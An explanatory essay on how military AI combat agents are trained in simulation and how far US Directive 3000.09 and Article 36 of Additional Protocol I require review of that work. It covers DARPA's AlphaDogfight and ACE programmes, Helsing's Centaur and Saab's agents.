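# Weapons review and military AI agents developed entirely in simulation

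## How military agents are trained in simulation and how weapons programmes are staged

A military AI agent is a program that decides how an aircraft, a vehicle or a unit of troops should act in combat. Developers can train, test and revise one thousands of times in a simulator before it runs on real equipment. Two well-known sets of rules cover how states review new weapons. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires top Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that the United States has not ratified, obliges its parties to assess whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. An agent can acquire most of its combat behaviour before the first of the Pentagon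 approvals is required, and lawyers disagree about how early the treaty duty begins. Whether either set of rules applies to that early work depends on what the work involves and at what stage of a weapons programme it takes place.

### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. It produces a trained policy, a decision rule (usually a neural network) that turns the agent's observations into actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for a simulated F-16 that a Lockheed Martin team built for a dogfighting contest, in enough detail to follow a single cycle.

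Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator passes the agent a list of numbers: the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, the agent's own fuel, and its opponent's remaining "health". The agent's network converts that list into settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. A flight model then calculates where the aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later, and the cycle repeats. A fight lasts at most 300 simulated seconds, so the agent makes up to 15,000 of these decisions.

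A formula called the reward function then scores the agent. Under the contest's rules, an agent did damage only while its opponent was inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An untrained agent may never get an opponent into so narrow a cone, and then it has nothing to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added intermediate rewards, a technique called reward shaping. The agent gained points for closing on its opponent from behind and lost points for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low. The altitude penalty was close to zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at 1,000 feet, the height at which the contest counted an aircraft as lost.

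The training software then stores the agent's experiences, draws them out in batches of 256 and adjusts the network's parameters a little each time. In the algorithm that Lockheed used, a second network learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given action, and the first shifts towards actions with high estimates. The goal is to maximise the expected sum, over all time steps, of r + αH, where r is the reward, H measures how random the agent's choices are, and α sets how much that randomness counts. The H term keeps the agent trying manoeuvres it has not yet settled on. A saved copy of the network with its parameters fixed is one version of the trained policy.

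Modest changes to the reward function produce agents that fight in recognisably different ways. Lockheed trained three specialist policies, two of which used the same reward formula but weighted gun position differently. For the "aggressive shooter", the weight on having the opponent in its sights rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet. For the "conservative shooter", it stayed at 3. The aggressive shooter learned to take close, damaging shots that could leave it open to a counter-manoeuvre, while the conservative shooter learned to hold an attacking position even when it earned few points there. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks, and the team reworked the formulas until the behaviour looked right. Another network chose which specialist should fly, ten times a second. The finished network runs without the reward formulas, so they do not need to be supplied with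 it.

### Opponents, scale and the move to hardware

An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. One remedy is self-play, in which the agent fights earlier versions of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the contest's simulator and practice opponents. The newest agent fights stored versions, and faces strong ones more often than weak ones. Once it wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the store, raises the version number and starts again, so version numbers can climb without anyone watching the fights.

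Lockheed trained its agents through self-play and against thirty other opponents, starting with easy scripted ones. It also varied the starting positions, from highly defensive to highly offensive. To pick an entry for the final, the team ran successive agents through 100 fights against each of three test opponents and chose the one with the best margin of wins over losses. This was agent 9b, although the series ran to at least 11b. The agent that leaves a simulator is therefore chosen from many, and is not necessarily the latest.

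Training these agents takes a great deal of data, which is the main reason for using a simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), a US Army study, notes that current algorithms often need millions of simulation steps. It calls for training simulators that run faster than real time, in many parallel copies, and with randomised conditions so that the resulting policies work in unfamiliar situations. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) adds that data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and, in defence, often classified, while a simulator is safe and cheap.

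Training times vary widely. Lockheed took up to a month to train each specialist, even with a rented machine running 21 copies of the simulator at once. The Brazilian agents of Dantas and colleagues, which fight two against two beyond visual range, took roughly three to seven hours per training run, but their task was much simpler. The aircraft held a constant altitude, and the trained policy controlled only the engagement, while hand-written rules handled collision avoidance and the return to base. A team can produce a new version overnight when a run takes only a few hours.

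Moving a version out of the simulator means connecting the same network to real sensors and controls. Problems can appear well before the network reaches an aircraft. When Lockheed ran its agent on a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around a millionth. These differences compounded fifty times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting observations to six decimal places and actions to two during training.

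The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a trained policy behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on real equipment. The contest simulator, for instance, supplied exact positions with no sensor noise, which no radar does. Developers try to narrow the gap with more realistic models and varied settings, then with tests that put the real flight computer in the loop, and finally with flights under a safety pilot. Dantas and colleagues have not yet done in-the-loop testing, which they name as their next step towards deployment.

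### Air Combat Evolution, 2019 to 2024

The best-documented case of AI agents moving from simulator to aircraft is Air Combat Evolution (ACE). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the programme in 2019. It has since ended, but later projects have taken much the same approach.

ACE began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, the contest for which Lockheed built its agent. Eight teams, from large contractors to a four-person firm, prepared for less than a year, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). In the final rounds in August 2020, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4 to win the title. Its agent also won 5 to 0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality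 headset.

Accounts at the time credited Heron's agent with four billion simulated dogfights, or about twelve years of experience. The two figures cannot both be right, since each fight would then have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The four billion were more likely simulation steps. Twelve years is still far more close combat than any human pilot gets.

DeMay and colleagues concede that the agents had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information", and they attribute Heron's success largely to accurate head-on gun attacks. Knowing an opponent's exact position makes that kind of shot easier. The result showed that reinforcement learning could produce expert dogfighting under the simulator's rules, but not how much of that skill would transfer to a real aircraft.

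Development continued in simulation for another two years. Johns Hopkins APL describes follow-up scrimmages with tougher opponents and two-against-one fights. DARPA had planned to move to small drones and then to full-sized aircraft, but it skipped the drones, which saved a year or more according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew their own agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Those first flights used simulated adversaries and weapons and carried a safety pilot. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he thought normal at that point.

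The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense Department figures reported by DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force release, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The line count is an imperfect measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining a network alters its parameters but not necessarily its code. The release also does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the changes, lists agents, control laws and onboard software among the components that teams revised between flights.

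By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but gives no scores. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A.

### Centaur and after

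The Swedish flights of 2025 took much less time to prepare. Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German defence company Helsing, was trained by self-play and flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June. Helsing (2025) reports that the project went from conception to flight in less than six months. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

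Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* also describes a third flight, against a real Gripen D, in which testers varied starting distances and speeds and at times cut off command data. Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at Helsing, estimated that the agent on that flight had gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. He also counted the ability to change and update the model among the project's main successes. These figures come from the vendor, and simulated experience is only as useful as the simulator is accurate. But even if the figures are heavily inflated, the agent could still be retrained between one test flight and the next.

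Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since built agents of its own. In a 2025 presentation, its head of advanced programmes had already pointed to the Gripen E's avionics, which accept third-party software easily, and to the set of simulators that reinforcement learning needs (Nilsson, 2025). Saab announced the agents in early November 2026, and AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reported that they were trained for a variety of air combat tasks. They have accumulated millions of simulated flight hours, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, and have flown a Gripen E beyond visual range. Saab did this without a dedicated experimental aircraft like the X-62A. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company is aiming for possible operational deployment within months.

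The comparable US effort is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the Air Force intends to fly uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025 respectively. Shield AI, whose agents had flown on the X-62A, is one of the mission software suppliers. It matters for weapons review that this is a programme to buy aircraft rather than an experiment like ACE.

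### The stages of a US weapons programme

A conventional US weapons programme moves through stages separated by formal decision points called milestones. Simulated development means training, testing and revising an agent that acts only on a computer model of the world. It can happen at any stage, but its purpose differs from stage to stage.

| Stage | What happens | Likely work in the simulator |
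|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Research, early prototyping and experiments, before a formal weapons programme exists | Designing reward functions, self-play, first complete agents |
| Technology maturation | A programme office builds prototypes to find out whether the technology is ready | Retraining for a particular aircraft and its sensors |
| Formal development | Starting at Milestone B or an equivalent design review, engineers turn the design into a product | Testing and correcting candidate versions |
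| Fielding | Units receive the weapon for operational use | Training new versions as updates |

The right-hand column is an inference from the cases above. The Pentagon does not prescribe such a sequence for trained policies, and a company can do much of the work with its own money before any programme office is involved.

ACE falls entirely within the first row. A research agency ran it, the X-62A is a test aircraft, and Kohler writes of carrying ACE's lessons into "future programs of record", the Pentagon's term for funded acquisition programmes. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. An agent with ACE's history would therefore have completed years of simulated combat and real flights against a crewed fighter before its first senior review.

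Stages can also overlap. Breaking Defense places the Centaur flights in the concept phase of Sweden's future fighter programme, which has until 2031 to decide what to buy. But Centaur flew a fighter that is already in production, and Saab now talks of deployment in months. Reviewers of a new airframe would normally do their work in the long interval between concept and fielding. When the new item is software for an existing jet, that interval may hardly exist.

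### Three destinations for a trained policy

Some trained policies end up installed in a weapon or the aircraft that carries it, as Centaur did. Many never leave the office.

Planning staffs are one group of users. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype that trains agents in a simulator to recommend a plan to a squad or platoon leader. The prototype is a decision-support system, which means it advises a human and does not itself apply force. Its test case sets two squads of about ten soldiers against each other in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. Training runs on a single high-end gaming computer and is meant to produce an answer within six hours.

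For a mission to attack and destroy an enemy squad, the agent earns 5 points for eliminating the squad and loses 5 if its own squad dies. Each enemy killed adds 0.45, and each friendly soldier killed subtracts 0.50. The published list of rewards has no entry for harm to civilians, which is unsurprising because this is an early prototype and its scenario contains only the two squads. Still, these rewards would shape the plan a lieutenant receives, and the lieutenant would see the recommended route without the point values behind it.

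Other agents stay in the simulator as opponents or teammates. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss team that includes the government's defence technology centre trained fighter agents by self-play and then connected them to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. People in a mock cockpit can fly with or against them. The team intends its agents to stay "supportive rather than autonomous in life-critical scenarios". *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation by a US Marine officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, develops agents for wargames and lists education, training, analysis and operational planning among their uses, so a single agent could serve as both an opponent and an adviser.

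These groups train their agents in similar ways. The Swiss agents learned to attack, gain position and evade in an F-16 model running on JSBSim, the open-source flight software that the AlphaDogfight contestants also used. APL joined ACE to supply agents that served only as practice opponents for the contestants, so a reviewer who looked at its work in 2020 would have found a training aid. By December 2022, APL was flying its own agents on the X-62A. These were not necessarily the same networks, but APL used the same method and much of the same simulation software.

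## The view that review before development and before fielding is enough

Research such as Air Combat Evolution comes too early for either of the Pentagon's two senior reviews. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the department reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning the science and technology stage. Breaking Defense, which reported the remark, still listed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft at that stage in 2023.

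The 2023 text may soon be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text, so a new version was due in early September. The Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. For now, people outside the Pentagon can hold a programme only to the 2023 version.

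### The case for waiting

In his reported remarks, Horowitz states the rule without much argument, but there are good reasons for it. An agent that acts only on a simulator cannot hurt anyone. Lockheed's "aggressive shooter" took risks that would alarm a flying instructor, but the worst possible result was a lost contest. When Air Combat Evolution moved to a real aircraft, the first flights used simulated weapons and carried a safety pilot. Serious harm becomes likely only once somebody gives the agent real weapons and sends it on operations, and the second approval comes before that.

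Simulation can also produce too many agents for senior officials to review. Lockheed picked its contest entry from a long series, and self-play can add new versions without anyone watching. A senior review requires two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They cannot examine every saved copy of a network, and if the Pentagon made them try, they would probably sign whatever their staff gave them. Many research projects also end without producing a weapon, so much of the effort in early reviews would go to things nobody will ever use.

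An early review would also have little to examine. Reviewers have to judge how commanders will use a weapon, against which targets, in what surroundings and against what countermeasures. Lockheed's contest agent had no radar, no mission and no chain of command. By the time a programme reaches Milestone B, it should have a design and a plan for using it, which reviewers can compare.

The second approval then rests on test results. Supporters of this view argue that a bad habit an agent picked up in the simulator matters only if it affects what the weapon does, and that realistic testing should reveal it before anyone fields the weapon. The view depends mostly on this claim about testing. If tests regularly miss such habits, reviewers will miss them at both late approvals.

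Two of the other premises need qualifying. First, teams abandon versions far more readily than methods, as Johns Hopkins APL's move from practice opponents to flying agents showed, so a project can end while much of what it built remains in use. Second, the science and technology stage includes live experiments as well as simulation. Simulated development harms nobody, but whether field experiments harm anyone depends on how carefully people run them.

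### What applies before formal development

Horowitz's remark accurately describes senior review, but it goes too far as a description of the whole directive. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design and development through operational use. It binds every part of the Pentagon, including defence agencies such as DARPA.

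Paragraph 1.1.b lists what falls outside:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Research is not on the list. Another paragraph even makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing science and technology priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new ways to test it.

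Still, the directive's exclusions could cover a large share of agents developed in simulation. AGAMOTTO, the Army's planning prototype, only gives advice, so it is probably not a weapon system. The practice opponents that APL built in 2020 probably aren't weapon systems either. The X-62A may have counted as an unarmed platform on its first AI flights, since its weapons were simulated. The directive's duties all apply only to weapon systems, and people disagree about whether a trained policy can be one before anyone installs it.

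If an agent does belong to a weapon system, the services and agencies have several duties from the start of design. They must design the system so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also make failures unlikely, limit the damage when one occurs, and give the operator controls that a trained person can readily understand.

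The Pentagon's five AI principles apply during design and development as well. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that engineers must build the system so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

A less prominent clause, 2.9.d, may apply earlier than any of these. It directs the services and agencies to consider for support only systems that are technically feasible, consistent with the law and consistent with the directive's own standards. Read literally, this means a research manager should consider lawfulness before backing a project. The clause provides no procedure for doing so and does not require a lawyer's opinion.

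Section 3 calls for rigorous testing however a system is acquired, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which fairly describes much of what self-play produces. But it sets no date for the first tests. A team could train an agent this year, leave the analysis to a programme office several years later and still comply.

Research requires neither senior approval nor the preliminary legal review, which lawyers must complete before the decision to enter formal development. The directive's general clause on legal reviews covers the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon system, so under this text research needs no legal review unless somebody already intends to buy the result or put it into an existing weapon. Early work must still meet standards, but there is no fixed point at which anyone outside the project must confirm that it does.

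### When the two approvals fall due

Formal development begins at Milestone B for a major acquisition programme, and for any other programme after the preliminary design review that goes with the end of technology maturation. This rule works well enough for a new aircraft but is harder to apply to a new trained policy for an aircraft already in service, because such a project may never hold a preliminary design review.

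It is clearer when the second approval, before fielding, is required. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon system available for operational use, or putting it into such use, however the department acquired it. The definition explicitly includes prototyping efforts but leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. A unit that took an experimental agent to war would therefore be fielding it, and would need approval even if the agent had never been part of a conventional programme. For US software developed as quickly as Helsing's Centaur, the approval before fielding may be the only one with an obvious date.

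### Systems that need no senior review

Many weapons never come up for either approval. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups, three of which may attack only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people:

- semi-autonomous weapon systems with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or massed attacks
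- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would seem to include some kinds of jamming

The first exemption, for semi-autonomous systems, matters most for air combat. These systems are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. They may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets and choose when to fire. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not.

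Suppose the Air Force put an agent like Lockheed's into an armed uncrewed jet. If a controller assigns it one enemy flight and leaves the rest to the agent, the jet is probably semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the controller sends it to patrol an area and shoot down any fighter of a certain model, it is autonomous and needs two approvals. The jet could use the same network in both cases. Centaur, which signalled to the Gripen's pilot when to fire, would probably count as semi-autonomous if the American rules applied to it.

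It is reasonable to draw the line there because the directive is mainly about machines that choose what to attack. It applies to autonomy of any kind, with or without AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who expected some autonomous weapons to contain no AI. But as a result, how much combat behaviour an agent learned in simulation does not affect whether senior officials review it.

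The exemptions for defensive systems are also broader than they first appear. Zachary Kallenborn, then a fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside.

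The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for defending installations to weapons located elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense took this to mean that a weapon could keep firing after losing contact with its remote supervisor. That reading may be wrong, because the exemption covers only operator-supervised systems. By definition, these must let an operator step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, which an operator who has lost the link cannot do.

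### What the officials check

If the imaginary jet does need a senior review, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman must verify seven points before formal development. The right-hand column applies each point to an agent with the same history as Lockheed's contest entry.

| What the officials verify | What it would mean for the contest agent |
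|---|---|
| 1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | The agent had no operator, so engineers would have to add controls and a way to plan missions |
| 2. The system completes engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or gets further operator input | The simulator ended each fight after 300 seconds, and the jet would need a cut-off of its own |
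| 3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets | Each contest fight involved two aircraft and no bystanders |
| 4. The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | A different graphics processor was enough to turn some wins into losses |
| 5. Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests would need imperfect sensor data, which the contest simulator did not supply |
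| 6. Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles and its responsible AI strategy | Programme staff would need a suitable understanding of how the team trained the agent |
| 7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review with the Pentagon's General Counsel | Lawyers would assess the jet and its intended use, possibly for the first time |

None of the seven points mentions simulators, reward functions or training opponents. A determined reviewer could still examine them under the third point, which covers the system's target selection and engagement logic, because much of that logic in a trained policy comes from training. But the officials can decide how far back into training to look. The fifth and sixth points concern plans, so a programme can pass them before running the tests.

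The review before fielding focuses more on results. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the officials look for demonstrated performance under realistic conditions, trained operators and a completed legal review. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the system's surroundings, its data inputs and the way people use it. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system promptly to correct unintended behaviour.

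### Retraining after approval

Correcting unintended behaviour in a trained policy will often mean retraining it, which produces a new version. An approved system needs a new senior review before formal development, and another before fielding, if its "system algorithms" change so substantially that it falls outside the scope of its approval. Changes to its missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures can also make these new reviews necessary.

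The directive defines neither "system algorithms" nor "substantially". Suppose officials approved the jet with a version trained like Lockheed's "conservative shooter", and the contractor later retrained it with the weights of the "aggressive shooter". This could change only the network's parameters, leaving its structure and the surrounding code as they were. The jet would then have the same algorithm if the term means the code, but a new one if it means the rule that turns observations into actions, since the jet would behave differently enough for an opposing pilot to notice.

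The second reading suits learned behaviour better, since training puts most of it into the parameters. Even so, the change has to take the jet outside what officials approved, and whether it does depends largely on how they worded the approval. Almost any retrained version would fit an approval for "air combat against crewed fighters", but few would fit an approval of one tested version for one set of missions.

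Once a system has been through its initial operational tests, the services must test even smaller changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The Department of Defense wants them to use automated tools such as simulation for this whenever feasible. A retrained version could therefore have its safety checks in a simulator without returning to the three officials. Officials had no approved version, however, with which to compare the versions that came before the first approval.

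### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries involved, or the Vice Chairman, may request a waiver. The text does not define urgent need and sets no time limit on a waiver.

Paragraph 4.2 allows the Deputy Secretary to waive Section 4, which contains the senior officials' checks, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires their approval. It does not mention the testing duties in Section 3 or the separate clause on legal reviews of weapons that the Pentagon intends to acquire. On a plain reading, a service could field a system under the waiver without senior approval, but it would still have to test the system and have lawyers review it.

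The waiver removes the one occasion on which officials from outside the programme have to look at the whole system together. Simulated development could make a waiver tempting in wartime, because some agents train in a few hours, and a commander who knows that a better version could be ready tomorrow will not want to wait for three signatures.

The United States Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, describe the system and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, although the Secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive, so the revision now under way cannot remove it. The same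 section adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Reviews in practice

There is very little public evidence of how well this review process works. In 2019, about seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the features that call for a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The word "required" fits the first explanation a little better, which is also plausible because the exemptions are broad and weapons programmes move slowly.

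By 2023 officials were saying even less about their use of the review process. On 30 January the Pentagon briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's founding coordinator, said that when someone asked how the Pentagon had used the process, officials declined to comment on specific weapons. Breaking Defense asked the Pentagon its own question again and had no answer by the time it published.

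No senior reviews had taken place by 2019, so the claim that two approvals catch whatever goes forward is largely untested. This does not show that the process failed, since there may have been nothing to catch, but the Pentagon could not point to any dangerous design that a senior review had stopped or improved. Outsiders cannot tell whether a review has done so since.

Part of the trouble may have been that nobody knew how to start a review. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and he later wrote *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary on its successor. He told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive did not explain what a programme had to do or whom it should approach. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a permanent working group drawn from the offices concerned, including lawyers and testers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the changes were meant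 to give programme managers a "green light", because they would now know which criteria to meet.

The working group also advises services and agencies, on request, on whether a system needs senior approval and what problems a review might raise. The directive does not limit this advice to programmes close to Milestone B, so a laboratory could seek it through its service while an agent is still in the simulator, though it does not have to.

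### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the reply

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the new directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having processes for autonomous weapons, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that such weapons raise. It also found that the directive did not radically change the 2012 original. Horowitz similarly described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The two disagree about whether a review procedure is enough. In Wareham's view, the directive makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons, as long as developers follow existing law and ethical principles, and does nothing to stop such weapons from spreading.

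The waiver is harder to accept because the Pentagon has been silent about past cases. The people who may request a waiver and the person who grants it all work in the same department, and the directive does not require them to tell anyone else. Before Congress intervened, an outsider who heard that no weapon had gone through a senior review could not find out whether none had needed a review or the Deputy Secretary had waived it.

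Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is harsher. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on military use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. A dispute with a supplier is weak evidence about how officials conduct senior reviews. It is still somewhat relevant, because the Pentagon runs the review process, can waive it and will not discuss it, so relying on the process requires trust in the Pentagon.

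Defenders mainly reply that Human Rights Watch is judging the directive as an arms-control measure, which the Pentagon did not write it to be. The directive sets requirements that every such system has to meet and, as Horowitz said in the briefing covered by Breaking Defense (2023), "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Defenders can also point out that testing and legal review continue when the senior approvals are waived, and that Congress is now told of each waiver within a month.

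Secrecy is harder to defend. An enemy would learn very little from the number of reviews without the names of the weapons, and the Pentagon was willing to give that number in 2019. The Pentagon does have good reason to keep quiet about what a particular weapon can do, and the congressional committees can see material that the public cannot.

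## The view that legal review must begin when a weapon is studied

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It therefore includes research, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out by Horowitz's account. During that work, a state party must determine whether "employment" of the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to the state. More than 170 states are parties, and on a plain reading their duty starts with study, before anyone has built a prototype.

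Lawyers at the Red Cross and some academic specialists read the law as requiring legal review to begin when a weapon is studied. It is harder to say what counts as study and what a lawyer can usefully determine about an agent that exists only in a simulator.

### Origins of the article

Before 1977, states regulated conventional weapons by limiting how armies could use them and by restricting particular types. McClelland, who was then reviewing land equipment for the British Army, explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that both methods had gaps. A government could get round a limit on use by developing a weapon with different capabilities, or interpret a weapon's characteristics so that it fell outside a ban. Article 36 addressed these gaps by requiring each state to check its own new weapons. Some delegates at the drafting conference wanted an international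 committee to do the checking, but the final text did not create one.

*Legal Review of New Weapons* (Jevglevskaja, 2017) identifies Germany and the United Kingdom as the key states behind Article 36. The article may have been modelled on German rules, in force since 1961, that required weapon developers to follow existing law. But Jevglevskaja found no unequivocal evidence in the conference records of why the delegates adopted it, so the records are unlikely to settle how much they expected of a state when it studied a weapon.

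### Study, development, acquisition and adoption

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published detailed guidance on the article in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006). Lawand takes the four words to cover the whole of weapons procurement. She reads "study" as the research phase, including the first conception of a weapon, so a state that makes its own weapons should hold its first review while it is still working on the concept or design.

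Development covers building and testing prototypes. Lawand wants reviewers to examine the weapon again at this stage, because its technical characteristics and expected uses can change as engineers work on it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, expects this review to be more intensive than the one during the study stage.

Acquisition includes buying a weapon from another state or a company. The buyer has to do its own review before it signs the contract, and may not rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings. The weapon only has to be new to the buyer. The Lieber Institute's *Armenia’s Military Procurement from India and Article 36* gives the example of the Pinaka rocket system, which India has operated for decades but which is new to Armenia. In practice, states have tended to concentrate on technologically novel systems, which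 suggests a narrower reading of "new". An air-combat agent trained by reinforcement learning would probably count as new under either reading.

Adoption is a weapon's entry into service. Buchan thinks lawyers can finish the review at this last stage more quickly if they have already cleared the weapon during development or purchase.

The "or" in the list of stages leaves some room for disagreement. Lawand and Buchan read it as applying the duty at every stage a weapon passes through. A government could instead argue that one review is enough, at whatever stage it chooses, provided it comes before use. An ICRC factsheet is less strict than the ICRC's guide, recommending review at the earliest possible stage, "but in any case, prior to their employment". A state that reviews weapons only when it buys them could claim some support from the factsheet, but it would have trouble explaining why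 the drafters mentioned study at all.

### What counts as study

Buchan defines study broadly, as examination by a state or on its behalf, so it includes research that a ministry commissions from companies or funds at universities. If a government is studying a system for police work, the duty to review starts when it decides on a military application. If a company develops a weapon at its own expense for the open market, the duty starts when the state scrutinises that weapon, for example to decide on an export licence or a purchase.

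In *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) survey how nine countries conduct reviews rather than proposing a definition of "study". In summarizing the duty, they stress that a state must know whether a weapon is lawful before using it in an armed conflict, which is the latest point at which the state can comply. New Zealand, one of the nine, includes experimental weapons that are not yet in use in its reviews.

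Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Interpretation of Article 36*, concludes that states may vary the form and procedure of their reviews. States do not need a permanent review body, but any state that regularly develops or buys weapons must have some coherent way of examining them. This flexibility would allow a short consultation during research and a fuller review later.

None of these positions excludes simulated development. Weapon designers worked from drawings and calculations long before they had simulators, and Lawand's conception stage would include that kind of work. But these positions all concern weapons in general or AI in general, so applying them to agents that have only run in simulation is an inference.

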